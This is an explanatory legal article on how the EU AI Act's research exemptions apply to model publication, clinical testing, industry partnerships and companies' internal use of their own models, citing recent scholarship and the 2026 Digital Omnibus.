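Article 2(8), the pre-market exemption, covers research on an AI system or model that is still being developed, whatever the aim of the research. Once the system is in use, only Article 2(6), the scientific research exemption, can keep it outside the Act, and only if it was built and is used solely for science. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) sets out this division in detail. Recent disputes are mostly about how the division applies when researchers publish a model, test it on patients or work with a company.

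### When each exemption starts and ends

The pre-market exemption ends when the developer places the system on the market or puts it into service, and it never covers testing in real-world conditions. The scientific research exemption has no fixed end, so a laboratory can run an exempt system for ten years as long as it uses the system only for science.

One project can rely on both exemptions. While an astronomy department trains a program to classify galaxies, Article 2(8) exempts the work. When the department starts using the finished program in its studies, it puts the program into service, and the exemption in Article 2(6) applies instead.

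The Act still applies to an ordinary AI tool used in a laboratory, because its maker did not build it solely for science. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a university that buys a company's lung cancer program and uses it only for research.

The university usually loses little by this, because it is only a deployer, the final Act's word for a user. Deployers of any AI system must still help their staff learn about AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, ended the stricter requirement that deployers ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

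The rule is more of a problem for scientists who study a banned system that someone else built. Wernick and Meding (2026) warn in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that these scientists could be liable as deployers, because the Act bans using such systems as well as selling them. For one of the Omnibus's new bans, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, a recital leaves room for legitimate testing of whether a system complies, but the ban on social scoring has no such allowance.

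Meszaros and colleagues think it is also unclear whether the exemption covers a project that turns to research partway through. For example, a hospital might start building a program to detect skin cancer in patients, then decide to finish it purely for research. The exemption might not apply because the program did not have a scientific purpose from the start, but they point out that refusing it would be illogical, since the finished program serves only science.

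### What counts as scientific research?

The Act does not define "scientific research and development", so national authorities, and eventually the courts, will have to decide what it means. Until then, lawyers are relying on other EU laws to interpret the term, and those laws support different readings.

A recital in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, interprets scientific research broadly, including applied research, technological development and privately funded work. Many company laboratories would qualify under that reading. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, prefers a comparison with the EU's chemicals regulation, which, like the AI Act, separates scientific from product-oriented research. The chemicals regulation defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Pistillo draws two tests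 from the comparison, one based on the scale of the work and the other on its purpose.

Scale seems a weaker test than purpose. As Pistillo concedes, the Large Hadron Collider is enormous, yet nobody doubts that it is science. Purpose also fits the AI Act better, because Recital 25 already treats product-oriented research separately. But purpose is hard to prove, and a single project can have several.

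Meszaros and colleagues think the decisive factor is what an organisation does, so a company can qualify and a university can fail to. They accept, however, that public status may indicate scientific work.

The Commission has proposed defining scientific research in the GDPR. The BioMed Alliance (2026), which speaks for biomedical researchers, welcomed the proposal. The definition would not automatically apply to the AI Act, though a court might well look to it.

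### A diagnostic model in the laboratory

If a university trains a model to find lung tumours on scans, Article 2(8) exempts the training under any interpretation, even when the team hopes to sell the model. Data protection law still applies to the patients' scans.

The team then runs the finished model on archived scans and compares its answers with the known diagnoses. If the team built the model only to learn how such models make mistakes, Article 2(6) exempts the study, even if the study counts as putting the model into service.

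If the team hopes that hospitals will one day use the model, the sole-purpose condition probably fails. But the model's intended purpose is then to diagnose patients, and the team is not using the archived scans for that. The university has therefore not yet put the model into service, so Article 2(8) still exempts the study. To bring the study under the Act, an authority would have to argue both that the model was meant for hospitals and that a laboratory study was its first intended use, which are hard to reconcile.

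### Does publishing the model end the exemption?

The university then publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, alongside a paper. Wernick and Meding argue that this can bring researchers under the Act. Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and a developer can place something on the market without charging for it. Publication would also end the pre-market exemption, which lasts only until release.

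If they are right, the Act conflicts with normal scientific practice. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, encourages researchers to publish their code and models, and ICML, another leading conference, requires researchers to comply with the AI Act. Fines for breaking the rules for high-risk AI systems can reach €15 million, although Wernick and Meding think research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement.

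The best reply is that placing something on the market requires a commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, whether an activity is commercial is decided case by case, based on how regularly the supplier provides goods and the supplier's intentions. A university that posts one model with one paper probably isn't engaged in a commercial activity.

Wernick and Meding argue that "commercial" must have a broad meaning, because the Act plainly covers public authorities and a narrow meaning would exempt them. But a public authority that runs its own benefits software is "putting it into service", and that term doesn't require commercial activity. The Act can therefore cover the authority without treating every free download as commercial.

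Scholars also disagree about Article 2(6) itself. Meszaros and colleagues assume that it covers a system placed on the market solely for research. The text gives them some support, since it removes qualifying systems from the Act altogether. But anyone can download a public model and use it for any purpose. Hacker, Engel and Mauer, whose 2023 paper Pistillo quotes, thought a public release was unlikely to have science as its sole purpose.

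The university could probably avoid the Act's duties more easily by publishing only the model's weights, as Wernick and Meding also suggest. The high-risk duties apply to AI systems, and weights alone are only a model. The Act also places duties on general-purpose models, but a model that only finds tumours isn't one.

A website where visitors can upload scans is riskier, because adding an interface turns the model into a system. If the university presents the site as a diagnostic service, the system is likely to be high-risk. The final Act exempts open-source systems, which partly answers the concern that Spain and Portugal raised in 2021, but the exemption does not cover high-risk systems. The university could label the site "for research only", but it is uncertain how far a disclaimer would protect it.

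Researchers who publish general-purpose models are more exposed to the Act's duties. An open-source licence frees them from only some of these duties, and from none if the model poses systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to, for example, public health or safety. According to Wernick and Meding, a licence that restricts a general-purpose model to research would not count as open source, so researchers who use one could lose even that partial relief.

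### Where does clinical testing begin?

If the university then tests its model in a hospital and doctors use the results to treat patients, the pre-market exemption does not apply, because this is testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) probably does not apply either, since treating patients is a purpose other than research. The university could claim that the trial exists only to produce knowledge, but that claim is harder to defend once a patient's care depends on the model.

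The harder case is silent testing, where the model analyses new patients' scans but doctors never see its results. The best argument for exempting it is that it doesn't affect anyone's treatment, so it resembles a laboratory study on new data. Meszaros and colleagues reply that the Act defines real-world testing by the system's intended purpose and the place of the test. A diagnostic model that makes diagnoses in a hospital may meet that definition even if nobody reads them. Meszaros and colleagues would treat checks of the hardware or the data connection as development, because they don't test the model's ability to diagnose.

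Article 2(6) could exempt a silent test of a model built purely for science, because the exemption doesn't exclude real-world testing. A university that hopes hospitals will use its model can't rely on that exemption.

Sidley (2025), a law firm, reported that medical companies also feared a clinical study might count as placing a device on the market and trigger the full requirements before the study had shown whether the device worked. The Act does not count real-world testing as a release if the tester follows its rules for such trials, but those rules covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and most medical devices fall under a different annex. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's association, asked for confirmation that a clinical study would not count as placing a device on the market.

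Baker McKenzie's *Medical device AI in limbo* (2026) called this an "ugly gap". The European Parliament and Council closed much of it in the Omnibus by extending the rules on real-world testing to medical devices and other regulated products. Other laws on testing still apply, so a hospital trial must follow the EU's rules on clinical investigations.

### Can work with a company be purely scientific?

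Finally, the university shares its model with a company. If the company only joins a scientific study, Article 2(6) can still apply, because putting a system into service includes supplying it directly to its first user. If the company wants to develop a product, Article 2(8) exempts that development until the product is released. But if the university supplies a complete diagnostic system for a fee, it will struggle to deny placing the system on the market.

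When the company sells a high-risk product under its own name, it becomes the provider. The university may then have a smaller duty as a supplier: to agree in writing with the company on the information and technical access it needs. This duty does not apply to suppliers who make a component public under an open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The university could therefore avoid the written agreement by publishing the weights under such a licence.

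Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a later commercial deal retroactively cancels the research exemption. Nothing in Article 2 suggests that it does, and Recital 25 ties the duties to the release that results from the research. The university would have a weaker case if it had planned the deal from the start, because science would never have been the sole purpose.

Many projects have such plans from the start. Some funders require a company partner, and others require researchers to share their results with industry. Wernick and Meding, citing a 2025 article by the legal scholar Michèle Finck, call the exemption precarious in practice. They argue that a system fails the sole-purpose condition if it may also serve product-oriented research, and that researchers in a partnership often can't tell in advance which research will count as product-oriented.

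The counterargument is that a company can fund or take part in research without changing the system's purpose, which is what the sole-purpose condition concerns. Wernick and Meding themselves note that some commentators accept that the work of a unit such as Google Health could count as scientific in certain circumstances. Article 2(8) also allows partners who fail the condition to develop a product together before release, so the dispute matters most when they use a finished system on people.

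### Does the exemption invite evasion?

Wernick and Meding cite a 2023 article by Liane Colonna for the opposite concern, that companies could use a generous exemption to avoid their duties. Kazim and colleagues had raised a similar concern about the Council's draft.

Meszaros and colleagues describe four hypothetical cases in which a company disguises real-world testing as laboratory work. The company could test a system on patients outside the EU, feed live data into a supposed simulation, or place a silent recording device in a hospital. It could also split one product into several systems and declare only one of them for real-world testing. They do not claim that any company has tried these.

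The paper argues that such methods would probably fail because the Act applies to any system that affects people in the EU. This reasoning works for a device in a Belgian hospital, but less well for the paper's example of a Belgian company that pays an Indian one to test a model on patients in India. The Act can apply to a foreign test if someone uses the system's output in the EU, but the patients in that example are outside it.

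Companies are most tempted to evade the Act when they want to test unfinished systems on people, since Article 2(8) already exempts ordinary product development. Meszaros and colleagues suggest making research projects with private partners more transparent, but warn that strict enforcement could push honest research out of the EU.

### Models that never leave the company

AI companies often use their own models before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act can cover such use.

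The argument starts from the rule on own use, under which a company whose staff in the EU use an internal AI system has put that system into service. The duties for general-purpose models are harder to trigger, because they begin only when a company places a model on the market. But according to Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

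The companies' best argument comes from the same recital, which exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This would probably cover a model that summarises staff meetings, but it is less clear that it would cover one that writes the code for the company's next product.

A company might also rely on Article 2(8) by describing all internal use as development. Pistillo replies that this paragraph covers research on a model before it enters service, not the work the model does afterwards. If one model helps to train its successor, Article 2(8) exempts the development of the successor, but the older model is already in service.

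Pistillo reads the final exemption, Article 2(6), narrowly. On this reading, it could exempt a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, but not one that a company uses to make its training process more efficient, because that research is product-oriented. Pistillo admits that the distinction is unclear, since basic research may shape later products.

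His case is stronger for systems than for models. The rule on own use of systems is in the Act's articles, while the rule for models built into them is only in a non-binding recital. But the models matter more here, because developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice for these models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risk.

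### Guidance and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission has announced guidance on both exemptions, Articles 2(6) and 2(8). Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reported in November 2025 that the guidance would include how they apply to medicines and medical devices. According to the Commission's Interoperable Europe portal in January 2026, stakeholders wanted more detail on the research exemptions, among other topics, and the Commission would develop guidance on a range of practical issues during the year.

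The guidance on the exemptions does not appear to have been published yet. In a 2026 conference paper, Wernick and Meding call for an authoritative interpretation and note that the Commission cited medical research as the reason for urgency. Guidance focused on medical research might settle where clinical testing begins but leave unclear whether a computer scientist can safely publish a model. In any case, the guidance would not bind the courts.

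The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), did not change either exemption. The official text amends paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds a paragraph 13, but does not amend paragraphs 6 and 8. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also shows both paragraphs unaltered in its marked-up version of the Act.

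The Omnibus gave researchers more time by delaying the main high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models already apply, so the delay doesn't help researchers who study banned systems or companies that use their own models internally.
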